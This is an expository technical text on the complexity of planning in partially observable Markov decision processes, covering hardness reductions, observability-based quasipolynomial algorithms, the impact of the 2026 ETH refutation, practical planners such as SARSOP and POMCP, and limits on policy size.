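An algorithm that can approximate the best value as closely as we like may still be far too slow to use, as in the discounted example with 10¹¹⁶ histories. Over a finite horizon, even loosely approximate planning is PSPACE-hard in general. It becomes much easier, at least in theory, when every observation gives the agent enough information about the hidden state.

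### Why a margin does not help in general

The reduction from quantified formulas gives a false formula a value just below 1, partly because the POMDP checks only one of the m clauses and partly because a clause may fail under only one of the 2ᵏ possible sequences of coin flips. Lusena and colleagues found ways around both problems.

Repeating a random check widens the gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Suppose an agent observes nothing and has to satisfy a formula with 20 clauses. If no assignment satisfies them all, the agent passes a check of one random clause with probability at most 0.95. For a formula with m clauses, Lusena and colleagues chain m² copies of this check, or 400 here, and give the reward only if the agent passes every one. The agent's chance is then at most 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 800 million. If the formula is satisfiable, an agent that knows a satisfying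 assignment still passes with certainty.

Repetition alone can't overcome the coin flips, because it would take roughly 2ᵏ copies. Lusena and colleagues instead use Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, which translates any problem in PSPACE into a formula game against coin flips with a wide gap, meaning that either the first player has a strategy that almost always wins or every strategy almost always loses. Shamir's proof replaces logical formulas with polynomials because they make false claims easy to detect. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 10 inputs, so checking one input chosen at random from a million exposes a false claim with probability at least 0.99999.

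Lusena and colleagues turn these games into POMDPs with a large value in the first case and a much smaller one in the second. If a polynomial-time algorithm could always return a number between 1% of the best value and the best value itself, then P would equal PSPACE, and the same is true for any other constant factor. Because no reward in these POMDPs is negative, it is easy to tell whether the agent can expect more than zero, but hard to estimate how much more, even very roughly.

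For an agent that acts only on its latest observation, even finding a policy at least as good as the average one in polynomial time would prove that P = NP. In the walk through the clauses of a formula, every such policy earns 0 or 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the average over all policies is above 0, so any policy at least that good must earn 1 and so contains a satisfying assignment. A randomly chosen policy earns the average in expectation, but it will almost certainly earn 0 if few assignments satisfy the formula.

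These results concern a margin relative to the best value. A fixed absolute margin means little unless rewards have a fixed scale. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 turns a margin of 5 into a margin of 0.005 on the original problem, so an algorithm that achieved one absolute margin for rewards of any size could achieve any other by rescaling. For rewards between 0 and 1, the 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis shows hardness only for exponentially small margins. Later work showed that planning to within a constant margin is also PSPACE-hard, as *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out.

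The hardness depends on a horizon that grows with the problem. If the discount factor, the margin and the range of rewards are fixed, only a fixed number of steps matter, and backward induction over histories takes polynomial time. But with a discount factor of 0.95 and a margin of 0.01, the running time grows like the product of the number of actions and the number of observations, raised to the 149th power. Lusena and colleagues extend their hardness results to discounted problems by making the final reward large enough to cancel the discounting.

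### Observations that carry information

In the POMDPs built from formulas, the agent never observes anything about the clause that chance has picked. Golowich and colleagues examined what happens if observations always carry some information about the state. They measure how far apart two beliefs b and b′ are by adding up the differences over all states:

D(b, b′) = Σ over s of |b(s) − b′(s)|.

This distance is 0 for identical beliefs and 2 for beliefs with no state in common. Each belief also predicts a probability for every possible observation, and the same formula gives the distance between two such predictions. A POMDP is κ-observable if, at every step and for every two beliefs, the distance between the predictions is at least κ times the distance between the beliefs. (The paper writes γ for κ.)

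If a sensor shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, κ is 1/2. The random readings have the same distribution under any two beliefs, so the distance between the beliefs' predictions is half the distance between the beliefs. If the agent in the tiger problem heard the tiger with 85% accuracy after every action, κ would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. In the POMDPs built from formulas, κ is 0 because two beliefs that differ only about the clause predict the same observations.

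Observability does not restrict the transitions. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an engineer can often install a better sensor but may be unable to change the system's dynamics. The condition does require at least as many possible observations as states.

It isn't enough for every two states to produce different observations. Suppose chance has picked one of three clauses, each of which has two versions, and the agent receives one of four signals:

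| Clause | Signals in one version | Signals in the other version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

Any two of the six versions have at most one signal in common. But if the version is drawn at random at each step, every clause produces all four signals equally often, so the agent learns nothing about which clause it faces. Golowich and colleagues use a larger arrangement of this kind to encode satisfiability. For a formula with m clauses, planning to within less than 1/m of the optimal value would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable, so no polynomial-time algorithm can plan this accurately for all such POMDPs unless P = NP.

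### How a belief forgets its starting point

In an observable POMDP, an agent can start from a guessed belief, update it using only its recent actions and observations, and still end up with nearly the right belief. In the tiger problem, for example, suppose the tiger is behind the left door, and one agent starts with a belief of one half while another starts 99% sure that the tiger is on the right. For both agents, each sound from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. Ten listens produce, on average, seven more sounds from the left than from the right. With that difference, both agents give the left door a probability above 0.999.

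A single observation can also move two beliefs further apart. Suppose one agent gives the left door a probability of 0.90 and the other 0.99. A sound from the right lowers these to 0.61 and 0.95, which widens the gap from 0.09 to 0.33, while a sound from the left narrows it to less than 0.02. If 0.90 is correct, a sound from the left is more likely, and the average gap after one sound falls to 0.087. Forgetting therefore holds on average, but an unlucky history may still leave the two beliefs far apart.

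Golowich and colleagues prove that the average gap shrinks fast by tracking it through each step. An action applies the same random change to both beliefs, which never increases the gap. An observation then reduces the expected gap, measured by relative entropy, by exactly the relative entropy between the two beliefs' predictions of that observation. Observability guarantees that these predictions differ, but when the beliefs are already close, the guaranteed reduction may be tiny even compared with the gap. A 2007 analysis that relied on this guaranteed reduction proved only slow forgetting, which would have required an agent to remember more steps than the whole run contains.

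The 2022 proof tracks the square root of the gap, which also shrinks when the gap merely becomes more variable. If a gap of 1 turns into 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average stays at 1, but the average of its square root falls to 0.71. Golowich and colleagues show that an observation either makes the gap vary in this way or reduces it by a sufficient fraction. A refined version of this argument gives exponential forgetting. In the simplified form in the paper's introduction, an agent that starts from a uniform belief over S states and then updates it correctly for t steps has an expected distance from the true belief of at most

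(1 − κ⁴)ᵗ · S.

The planner can therefore use backward induction over windows of recent actions and observations instead of complete histories. For each possible window, it assumes that the agent was completely uncertain when the window began, computes the resulting belief, and records the best action. With H steps, A actions and O observations, it finds a policy within ε of the best in time

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε) / κ⁴),

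where C is a constant. For fixed κ this is quasipolynomial, between polynomial and exponential, because the exponent is only a logarithm of the problem's size.

The windows are still long. With κ = 1/2 and 100 states, the simplified bound, (15/16)ᵗ · 100, falls below 0.1 only after 108 steps. If there are 2 actions and 100 observations, there are about 3 × 10²⁴⁸ windows of that length, so no computer could store the table.

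Planning also requires a more accurate belief than this, because errors build up over the run. An average error of δ in the belief can reduce total reward by up to 2δH². For a run of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1 per step, keeping the loss below 1 requires a window of 225 steps, more than twice the length of the run. The theorem becomes useful only for very long runs, such as one of 10,000 steps, where a window of 297 steps is enough to keep the loss below 100.

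The simplified bound also leaves out constants. In the full proof, each step shrinks the gap by a factor of only 1 − κ⁴/2⁴⁰, so the bound rises from 108 steps to about 1.5 × 10¹⁴. A different argument in the same paper lowers it to about 2.3 million.

In practice, the influence of earlier beliefs may fade much faster than these guarantees suggest, because the theorem covers every κ-observable problem and every policy, including those for which it fades most slowly. If the state never changes, for example, each correct reading from the half-accurate sensor multiplies the odds of the true state against any other by 101, so a few readings are usually enough to identify it.

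### Guessing the state from one observation

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues showed that quasipolynomial-time planning is possible under a weaker condition, ρ-decodability. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. The rule may be randomized. For the half-accurate sensor with 100 states, guessing the state the sensor shows is right with probability 0.505.

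Suppose a robot's camera image always matches at most five places in a building. Picking one of the five at random is right with probability at least 1/5, so the problem is 1/5-decodable. If two of the places look exactly alike, the problem is not κ-observable for any κ above 0, because both places produce the same images. However, every κ-observable POMDP is at least κ²/9-decodable. Every POMDP with S states is 1/S-decodable, since the agent can guess a state at random, so ρ-decodability helps only when ρ is much larger than 1/S.

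In a proof that does not depend on forgetting, Dobson and colleagues treat every observation as if a hidden coin had been tossed first. With probability ρ/2, the guess is certain to be the true state, which they call a reveal. Otherwise, the observation comes from whatever distribution makes the overall probabilities correct. The agent never learns which guesses were reveals, but the chance of no reveal in L consecutive steps is only (1 − ρ/2)^L.

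If the agent knew that the last reveal happened exactly q steps ago, it could compute its belief from that step's guess and the actions and observations since then, ignoring everything earlier. Since it doesn't know q, its belief is a weighted average of at most L such beliefs, one for each possible time of the last reveal. The planner therefore keeps a window of L steps and a rounded list of weights. Events from long before the window can still affect the weights, so the method works even if the agent doesn't forget its distant past. Dobson and colleagues give an example in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states, but their method still runs in quasipolynomial time.

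The window is (2/ρ) · ln(4H²/ε) steps long. For ρ = 1/2 and a margin of 0.1, this is 52 steps for a run of 100 steps and 126 for a run of a million. Each step in the window now includes a guess as well as an action and an observation. With 2 actions, 100 observations and 100 states, there are about 10²²⁴ windows of 52 steps, close to the 10²²⁵ complete histories of the 100-step run. The rounded weights multiply the number of windows many times over, so for a 100-step run the method is slower than going through every history.

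Decodability is easier to check than observability. Linear programming finds the best guessing rule and its ρ in polynomial time, but Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best κ is NP-hard.

### A lower bound that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also argued that quasipolynomial time is close to the best possible for observable POMDPs. Their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three literals per clause) takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

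The proof turns a formula into a POMDP with a sensor that shows the true state with probability κ and a random state otherwise. In each trial, a clause is picked at random and the agent sets the variables, many at a time. For 400 variables and κ = 1/4, each action sets 10 variables, so a trial takes 40 steps. The sensor usually reveals the clause. But with probability 0.75⁴⁰, or about one in 100,000, all 40 readings are random, and the agent has to satisfy the clause without knowing which one it is. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the agent sometimes fails such a trial.

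The POMDP repeats the trial about 6 × 10¹⁶ times and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent never fails. The POMDP's value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 otherwise. Let K be the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. In this construction, log K grows roughly like √n, so K^(log K) grows exponentially in n. A planner accurate to within 0.1 and substantially faster than K^(log K) would therefore decide 3-SAT in less than exponential time, contradicting the hypothesis.

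On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon after. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The algorithm works for any fixed limit on clause length, and it also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a self-contained 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

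The exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough, but it shrinks very slowly relative to n. Ignoring constants, it is about 66% of n when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and about 13% when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Using the parameters in OpenAI's paper, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm that attains the stated bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store an input large enough for this version to do anything other than exhaustive search.

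The refutation removes the support for the planning lower bound but doesn't show that the bound is false. A much faster planner would still give a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, but this is no longer a contradiction because such algorithms now exist. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't provide a faster planner either. Fortnow notes that the algorithm doesn't speed up some other well-known NP problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The proofs that planning in general is PSPACE-hard, whether exact or near-optimal, never relied on the hypothesis.

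A weaker conjecture may restore most of the lower bound. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, it amounts to the claim that no algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are not that fast, because they divide the exponent n by only about √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Brunner and colleagues prove that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

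They do not discuss POMDPs, but their theorem covers the construction by Golowich and colleagues. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, then for any fixed κ up to 1/2 and any fixed ε above 0, no algorithm approximates the value of every observable POMDP to within 0.1 in time K^((log K)^(1−ε)). This still rules out polynomial time. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is unproved, and because it implies that P ≠ NP, proving it would be at least as hard as proving that P ≠ NP.

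## How search algorithms plan under hidden states

The quasipolynomial algorithms for observable and decodable POMDPs have strong guarantees, but on problems of ordinary size they can be slower than checking every history. The planners people use in practice give up at least one of these guarantees. Dobson and colleagues point out that these planners may either take exponential time or return a plan of unknown quality.

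### Plans as lines

Exact value iteration takes a full description of the POMDP and computes the best plan for every possible belief. In the tiger problem, let p be the agent's probability that the tiger is behind the left door. A fixed plan has one expected reward if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right. Its expected reward at belief p is a weighted average of the two, so plotting it against p gives a straight line. With one step left, the lines are:

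- open the left door: 10 − 110p;
- open the right door: 110p − 100;
- listen: −1.

The best value at any belief is the height of the highest line there, so the value function is the upper edge of all the lines. With one step left, the highest line changes from "open left" to "listen" at p = 0.1 and from "listen" to "open right" at p = 0.9. With more hidden states, flat surfaces in more dimensions replace the lines.

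A longer plan consists of a first action and a shorter plan for each observation. With 3 actions and 2 observations, the number of plans at each horizon is three times the square of the number at the previous horizon. Value iteration builds only a few of them because it prunes after every round, discarding each plan that is not better than the best of the others at any belief. It then builds longer plans from the remaining ones. Pruning does not reduce the best achievable value, because wherever a longer plan would use a discarded plan, some remaining plan is at least as good.

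| Horizon | All plans | Plans built from survivors | Plans left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |

One of the five remaining two-step plans is to listen, then open the left door if the sound comes from the right and listen again otherwise. Its expected value is 7.35 − 24.2p, and it is the best plan when p is between 0.02 and 0.39.

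Comparing plans in pairs misses some useless ones. At horizon 3, one plan's value, 6.35 − 24.2p, is the average of two others' values, 7.75 − 38.2p and 4.95 − 10.2p. Neither of those plans beats it at every belief, but at any given belief one of them is at least as good. The planner therefore uses linear programming to search for the belief at which a plan leads all the others by the largest margin, and discards the plan if that margin isn't positive.

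Value iteration builds only 147 of the 14 million four-step plans for the tiger problem, so the number of plans doesn't establish how hard the problem is. Proving hardness requires a reduction, like the one from quantified formulas, that applies to every algorithm, including those that never list plans.

Pruning helps less when many plans survive. Fijalkow and colleagues note that the value function can have exponentially many pieces, each belonging to a different plan. The number of plans to build also grows exponentially with the number of observations. With 5 surviving plans, 3 actions and 20 observations, the next round would build 3 × 5²⁰ plans, about 3 × 10¹⁴, even if it then discarded nearly all of them.

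Kaelbling and colleagues designed their witness algorithm to avoid building every possible plan. For each first action, the algorithm keeps a list of plans and searches for a belief, called a witness, at which changing what a listed plan does after one observation would make it better than every plan on the list. It adds the best plan for that belief and stops when no witness remains. Its running time is polynomial in the number of plans needed across the separate lists, which can be exponentially larger than the number that remain after the lists are combined.

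If an algorithm could always find the useful plans that remain at the end in time polynomial in their number, NP would equal RP, the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with mistakes only on "yes" cases. Finding these plans may therefore be hard even when there are few of them.

For a finite horizon, value iteration gives an exact answer if it finishes. Over an infinite horizon with discounting, the value function may have infinitely many linear pieces, so the planner stops once another round of iteration barely changes it. In a discounted version of the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the structure of the best policy settled at step 56.

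### Backing up values at sampled beliefs

Point-based planners also take a full description of the POMDP, but they update values only at a sample of beliefs. At each sampled belief, the planner tries every action, computes the belief that would follow each observation, and finds the highest existing line at that resulting belief. It combines these lines into a new one for each action and keeps the best, so there are never more lines than sampled beliefs. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) states that a round takes polynomial time, compared with exponential time for exact methods.

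The quality of the plan depends heavily on which beliefs the planner samples. In the three-step tiger problem, a planner that sampled only the belief p = 1/2 would never find opening a door worthwhile, so it would listen three times, for an expected reward of −3. If it sampled the five beliefs that the agent can reach with at most two listens, it would find the best plan, which has an expected reward of 2.72.

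Each line gives the value of a plan the agent could follow, so the highest line at any belief is a lower bound on the best value there. Point-based value iteration (PBVI), an early planner of this kind, has an error bound that depends on how densely the sample covers the beliefs. Fijalkow and colleagues note that this guarantee relies on discounting. A dense sample of all beliefs would be exponentially large, so a later planner, SARSOP, samples mainly the beliefs that a near-optimal policy would reach.

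SARSOP also computes an upper bound on the optimal value, which caps how much better an untried plan could be. HSVI, the planner that Smith and Simmons (2012) describe in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, does the same. If the upper and lower bounds meet, they equal the optimal value.

One way to get an upper bound is to imagine that the agent receives extra information, which can never lower its best expected reward. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, illustrate this with a guessing game. The world is in one of two equally likely states, and a correct guess earns 1. The agent may also wait, which switches the state with probability 0.2 and reveals nothing, so the best value is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95, different assumptions about extra information give these upper bounds:

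- If the agent will see the current state after waiting, it can wait once and guess correctly, for a bound of 0.95.
- If it sees each state one step late, it can wait once and guess that the state hasn't changed, for 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.
- If it sees each state two steps late, it can wait twice and guess the original state, for 0.95² × 0.68, or about 0.61.

SARSOP traditionally starts from the one-step-delay upper bound and tightens it at the beliefs it visits. It can extend the tighter bound to other beliefs because the value function is convex, which means that the value of a mixture of two beliefs is at most the same mixture of their values. The function is convex because an agent that learned which of the two beliefs applied could do at least as well as one that knew only the mixture.

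Krale and colleagues ran SARSOP on standard test problems with a discount factor of 0.95. It solved the tiger problem in under a second, to within a relative margin of 0.001. On several others, a wide gap remained after an hour:

| Problem | States | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, where a robot sees its column but not its row | 36 | 6.42 | 7.04 |
| Hallway2, a navigation problem | 92 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
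| Tag, a pursuit problem | 842 | −10.82 | −6.29 |
| RockSample (7, 8), a search for valuable rocks | About 12,500 | 21.93 | 25.01 |

The policy for Hallway2 might earn anywhere from 39% to 100% of the optimal value. Starting from the two-step delay lowered the upper bound to 0.85, which still leaves a wide gap. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty here, since RockSample has more than a hundred times as many as Hallway2 but a much smaller relative gap.

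### Sampling possible futures

Monte Carlo planners use a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward, so they don't need tables of probabilities. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that a planner with such a simulator can choose near-optimal actions in time that does not depend on the number of states.

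From the current state, the planner simulates each of k actions C times, then repeats this from every resulting state until it reaches depth H. It then works backward, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the best action at each state. Building the whole tree takes on the order of (kC)^H steps. The samples may give a poor estimate of which states are likely to come next, but the planner only needs a good estimate of the average value of those states.

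The guarantee requires an enormous amount of computation. Suppose there are 2 actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than 10 in total. For a margin of 1, the theorem requires a depth of 79 and about 10⁸⁷² steps. Kearns and colleagues found that taking fewer samples deeper in the tree reduces the running time to roughly its square root, which here is still about 10⁴³⁶ steps.

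They also proved that exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable for a planner whose only information about the problem comes from the simulator. For example, an agent might turn left or right at each step through a tree in which only one final position has a reward. After 30 steps there are more than a billion final positions, and the planner has to visit them one by one to find the reward.

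The theorem covers MDPs. A planner could apply the method to a POMDP by treating histories as states. The huge number of histories would not itself be a problem, but the planner would have to sample from the correct belief after each simulated history, which can be hard. Even if sampling were easy, the running time would still grow exponentially with the horizon, so the method is consistent with the PSPACE-hardness result.

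In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng looked for the best policy within a restricted class, such as policies with limited memory. If the class is simple enough, the time needed doesn't depend on the number of states. The best policy in the class may still be far from optimal, as the best memoryless policy is in the tiger problem.

### POMCP

Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced a planner called POMCP that concentrates its simulations on promising actions. It represents the agent's belief by a collection of sample states, called particles, and builds a tree of possible histories. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle. Within the tree, the planner picks the action a with the highest value of

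V(ha) + c · √(log N(h) / N(ha)),

where V(ha) is the average total reward so far after taking a in history h, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favors actions the planner has rarely tried. With c = 10, suppose one action has averaged 5 over 90 trials and another has averaged 3 over 10 trials. Their scores are about 7.3 and 9.8, so the planner tries the second action again.

When a simulation leaves the tree, the planner picks the remaining actions by a simple rule, such as choosing at random. It then adds one new history to the tree and updates the averages along the path. When the planner's time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average.

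After a real observation, POMCP updates its belief by simulating the chosen action from its particles and keeping the resulting states whose simulated observation matches the real one. If the real observation was very unlikely, there may be no matches. Silver and Veness reduced this problem by adding slightly altered copies of existing particles. To make POMCP competitive with SARSOP in its experiments, *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) had to supply the true belief whenever POMCP's own belief collapsed.

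If the belief is exact and the exploration constant c is suitable, POMCP's value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows. This guarantee doesn't give a practical limit on the number of simulations needed. Early averages depend heavily on the simple rule used to choose actions outside the tree, so an action that leads to high reward only after a precise sequence of later actions may have a low estimated value for many simulations.

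Silver and Veness tested POMCP on problems far too large for exact methods. In a version of the game Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states, it sank all the ships on average more than 50 moves sooner than random play. A planner that simulated each action without building a tree did almost as well, so most of this improvement came from simulation alone. The tree helped more in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. Without any hints about the game, POMCP scored about 260, compared with 130 for simulation alone.

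In RockSample (n, k), a robot on an n × n grid tests k rocks with a noisy sensor and collects the valuable ones. With hints about which actions to prefer and one second per action, POMCP scored 20.71 on RockSample (7, 8), compared with 21.39 for SARSOP. On RockSample (11, 11), POMCP scored 20.01 and SARSOP scored 21.56. On RockSample (15, 15), which has more than 7 million states, POMCP scored 15.32 and SARSOP could not run.

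### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer planners have improved on POMCP's score for the largest of these problems. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) allowed three seconds per step for planners that work during the run and one to six hours for those that work beforehand. The table shows average discounted rewards on RockSample.

| Planner | When it plans | (7, 8) | (11, 11) | (15, 15) |
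|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | Beforehand | 21.45 | 21.56 | Could not run |
| POMCGS | Beforehand | 21.13 | 19.24 | 16.28 |
| DESPOT | During the run | 21.08 | 20.55 | 18.32 |
| AdaOPS | During the run | 20.93 | 20.17 | 17.81 |
| POMCPOW | During the run | 20.55 | 19.51 | 16.57 |

DESPOT fixes a set of scenarios in advance, each with a starting state and all the random outcomes that will follow. With 500 scenarios, an action can lead to at most 500 different observations in the search tree, even if millions are possible. The planner also keeps lower and upper bounds on the value of each belief in the tree. According to *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026), DESPOT returns an optimal action with high probability if it has enough time. The comparison by You and colleagues gives no upper bound for RockSample (15, 15), so it doesn't show how far DESPOT's score of 18.32 is from the best possible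 score.

POMCGS, the planner developed by You et al., merges similar beliefs to reuse the same plan for all of them. This works poorly when the agent has to make fine distinctions. In Laser Tag, a robot chases a target using a sensor with about 1.5 million possible readings. Although the problem has only 5,830 states, POMCGS scored −19.42, while the three planners that planned during the run scored between −9.5 and −8.8.

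Faster hardware and parallel simulation also help. The planner in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) ran on a laptop with a graphics processor. It controlled two robots that searched a 20 × 20 grid with 20 rocks and had 625 joint actions available at every step. It clearly outscored POMCP and a parallel version of DESPOT at every time limit from 0.01 to 1 second per step.

More time doesn't always help a planner much when its guarantee holds only in the limit. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) tested planners in a three-dimensional maze where the agent has trouble determining its own position. POMCP succeeded in 10% of runs with two seconds per step and 13% with ten, while the paper's new planner succeeded in 88% with ten. A rule that did no planning succeeded in 29%. It drew one state from the belief and took the action a heuristic suggested for that state.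 POMCP did not have that heuristic and chose among 16 fixed directions.

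## Why an optimal policy may be too large to store

SARSOP and POMCGS plan before the run so the agent can choose each action quickly from a stored policy. A policy is amortized if most of its computation happens beforehand in this way. If every POMDP had an optimal policy that was small enough to store and quick to use, PSPACE-hardness would matter much less, because someone could do the hard computation once and the agent could then act optimally in every later run.

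In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that for any polynomial limit on size, some finite-horizon POMDPs have no optimal policy that is both within the limit and quick to use. The result relies on an assumption stronger than P ≠ PSPACE. Spending more time computing a policy in advance does not help with these POMDPs, because no such policy exists.

### What counts as a short policy

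A policy written as a table has a row for every history, but the same policy can often be described more briefly. For example, a formula game might have 20 rounds, in each of which a coin sets a variable y and the agent must then give a variable x the opposite value. The agent's table has 2 rows for the first round, 4 for the second and so on, or 2,097,150 in total, while the rule "choose the opposite of the latest y" describes the same policy in one line. A theorem about the size of policies therefore has to cover every way of describing them.

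Golowich and colleagues make this precise with a fixed program T that takes a description d of a policy and the history so far, and returns the next action in polynomial time. The description could be a rule, a list of value-iteration plans or the weights of a neural network. The length of d and the running time of T must both be limited. If T had unlimited time, the POMDP itself would be a short description of its optimal policy, since T could plan from scratch at every step. If d could be any length, it could be the full table of actions for every history.

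The hardness of planning does not show that an optimal policy is large, because a solution that is hard to find may still be short. For an agent that observes nothing, finding the best plan is NP-hard, but the plan for a 100-step run is a list of 100 actions. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives a more extreme example, the halting problem, in which the answer to any instance is a single bit but no algorithm always finds it.

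### From short policies to two quantifiers

The proof relies on the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that starts with NP. A statement in NP has the form "there is a short string u that passes a quick check". At the second level, the form is "there is a short string u such that, for every short string w, the pair passes a quick check". An example is the statement that some circuit with at most 50 gates computes the same function as a given larger circuit, where u is the small circuit and w ranges over the possible inputs. Each further level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for every". In quantified formulas, the number of switches can grow with the number of variables, and deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete.

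Now suppose that every POMDP of size n had an optimal policy with a description of at most n³ symbols (any other polynomial would do). Take a quantified formula and build its POMDP as before, with coin flips in place of the opponent and a clause that chance picks in secret. The formula is then true exactly when this statement holds:

there is a description d of at most n³ symbols such that, for every sequence of coin flips, the policy d describes satisfies every clause.

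- If the formula is true, some policy wins with certainty, so every optimal policy does too. By assumption, one of them has a short description d. It must satisfy every clause for every sequence of flips, because each combination has a positive probability and a single failure would lower the policy's value below 1.
- If such a d exists, its policy is a winning strategy for the first player, so the formula is true.
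- Given d and a sequence of flips, checking is quick. The checker runs T once for each "exists" variable, then tests the clauses.

A formula with 40 alternating quantifiers has become a statement with two, because the single string d contains all the first player's replies and so all the opponent's moves can come after it. This order gives the first player no unfair advantage, because at each variable T receives only the earlier flips.

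The same translation works for every quantified formula, so PSPACE would equal the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The proof requires only that d exists, so it holds however long the policy takes to prepare.

### Why theorists doubt the collapse

If PSPACE equaled the second level, every higher level would equal it too. One short proposal, one short objection and a quick check would always be enough to settle whether a player can force a win in a thousand-move game of this kind. The collapse would also affect many problems other than games. PSPACE contains every problem that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, and, as Fortnow notes, it equals the class of problems with interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover.

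Nobody has proved that this collapse doesn't happen. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, give two reasons to believe a related claim, P ≠ NP, though neither is a proof. The first is that many people have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems and failed. The second, which they find more compelling, is that a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Similar reasons apply here, since a way to rewrite quantified formulas using only two quantifiers would let us express every problem in PSPACE with two quantifiers.

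Aaronson's 96% confidence is in P ≠ NP alone. It does not automatically carry over to the assumption about PSPACE, because neither claim is known to imply the other. A proof of the assumption would, however, settle whether P equals PSPACE by showing that they differ. If they were equal, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which lies between them, would equal both, and the assumption would be false.

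A 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams is a step toward separating P from PSPACE. Aaronson, in *Ryan Williams strikes again*, explains that any computation of t steps on a standard type of machine can run in close to √t memory. So some problems solvable with memory proportional to n need nearly n² steps on such a machine. If someone could repeat the argument to raise that exponent beyond every fixed number, it would prove P ≠ PSPACE.

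The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is not known to contradict the assumption that PSPACE does not collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even subexponential algorithms for all of NP, which according to *Computational Complexity* are far beyond the new result, are not known to imply such a collapse.

### Large policies in a fully visible world

An optimal policy may be too large even when the agent sees the complete state, provided the model is compact. Liberatore proves this with an MDP in which chance writes a satisfiability problem during the run:

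- Chance writes a formula with n variables, one random entry at a time, in full view of the agent.
- The agent declares the formula "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable".
- Chance then picks random values for the variables. "Unsatisfiable" earns 2 whatever happens. "Satisfiable" earns 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the values satisfy the formula and 1 if they don't.

If a formula has 10 variables and a single satisfying assignment, answering "satisfiable" has an expected reward of 2,048/1,024 + 1,023/1,024, or about 3, compared with 1 if the formula has no satisfying assignment. The agent should therefore answer "satisfiable" exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

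Every formula with n variables and three literals per clause can come up in the same MDP, so an optimal policy for it must solve satisfiability for all of them. If optimal policies were always short and quick to use, then for every n there would be a polynomial-size circuit that solved satisfiability for these formulas, even if nobody knew how to find it.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if such circuits existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Their argument resembles the one about policies. It replaces the statement "for every w there is a v" with "there is a circuit that, for every w, finds a suitable v", which moves "there is" to the front. This collapse would not necessarily include PSPACE, so Liberatore's result needs a somewhat different assumption from the 1987 theorem's.

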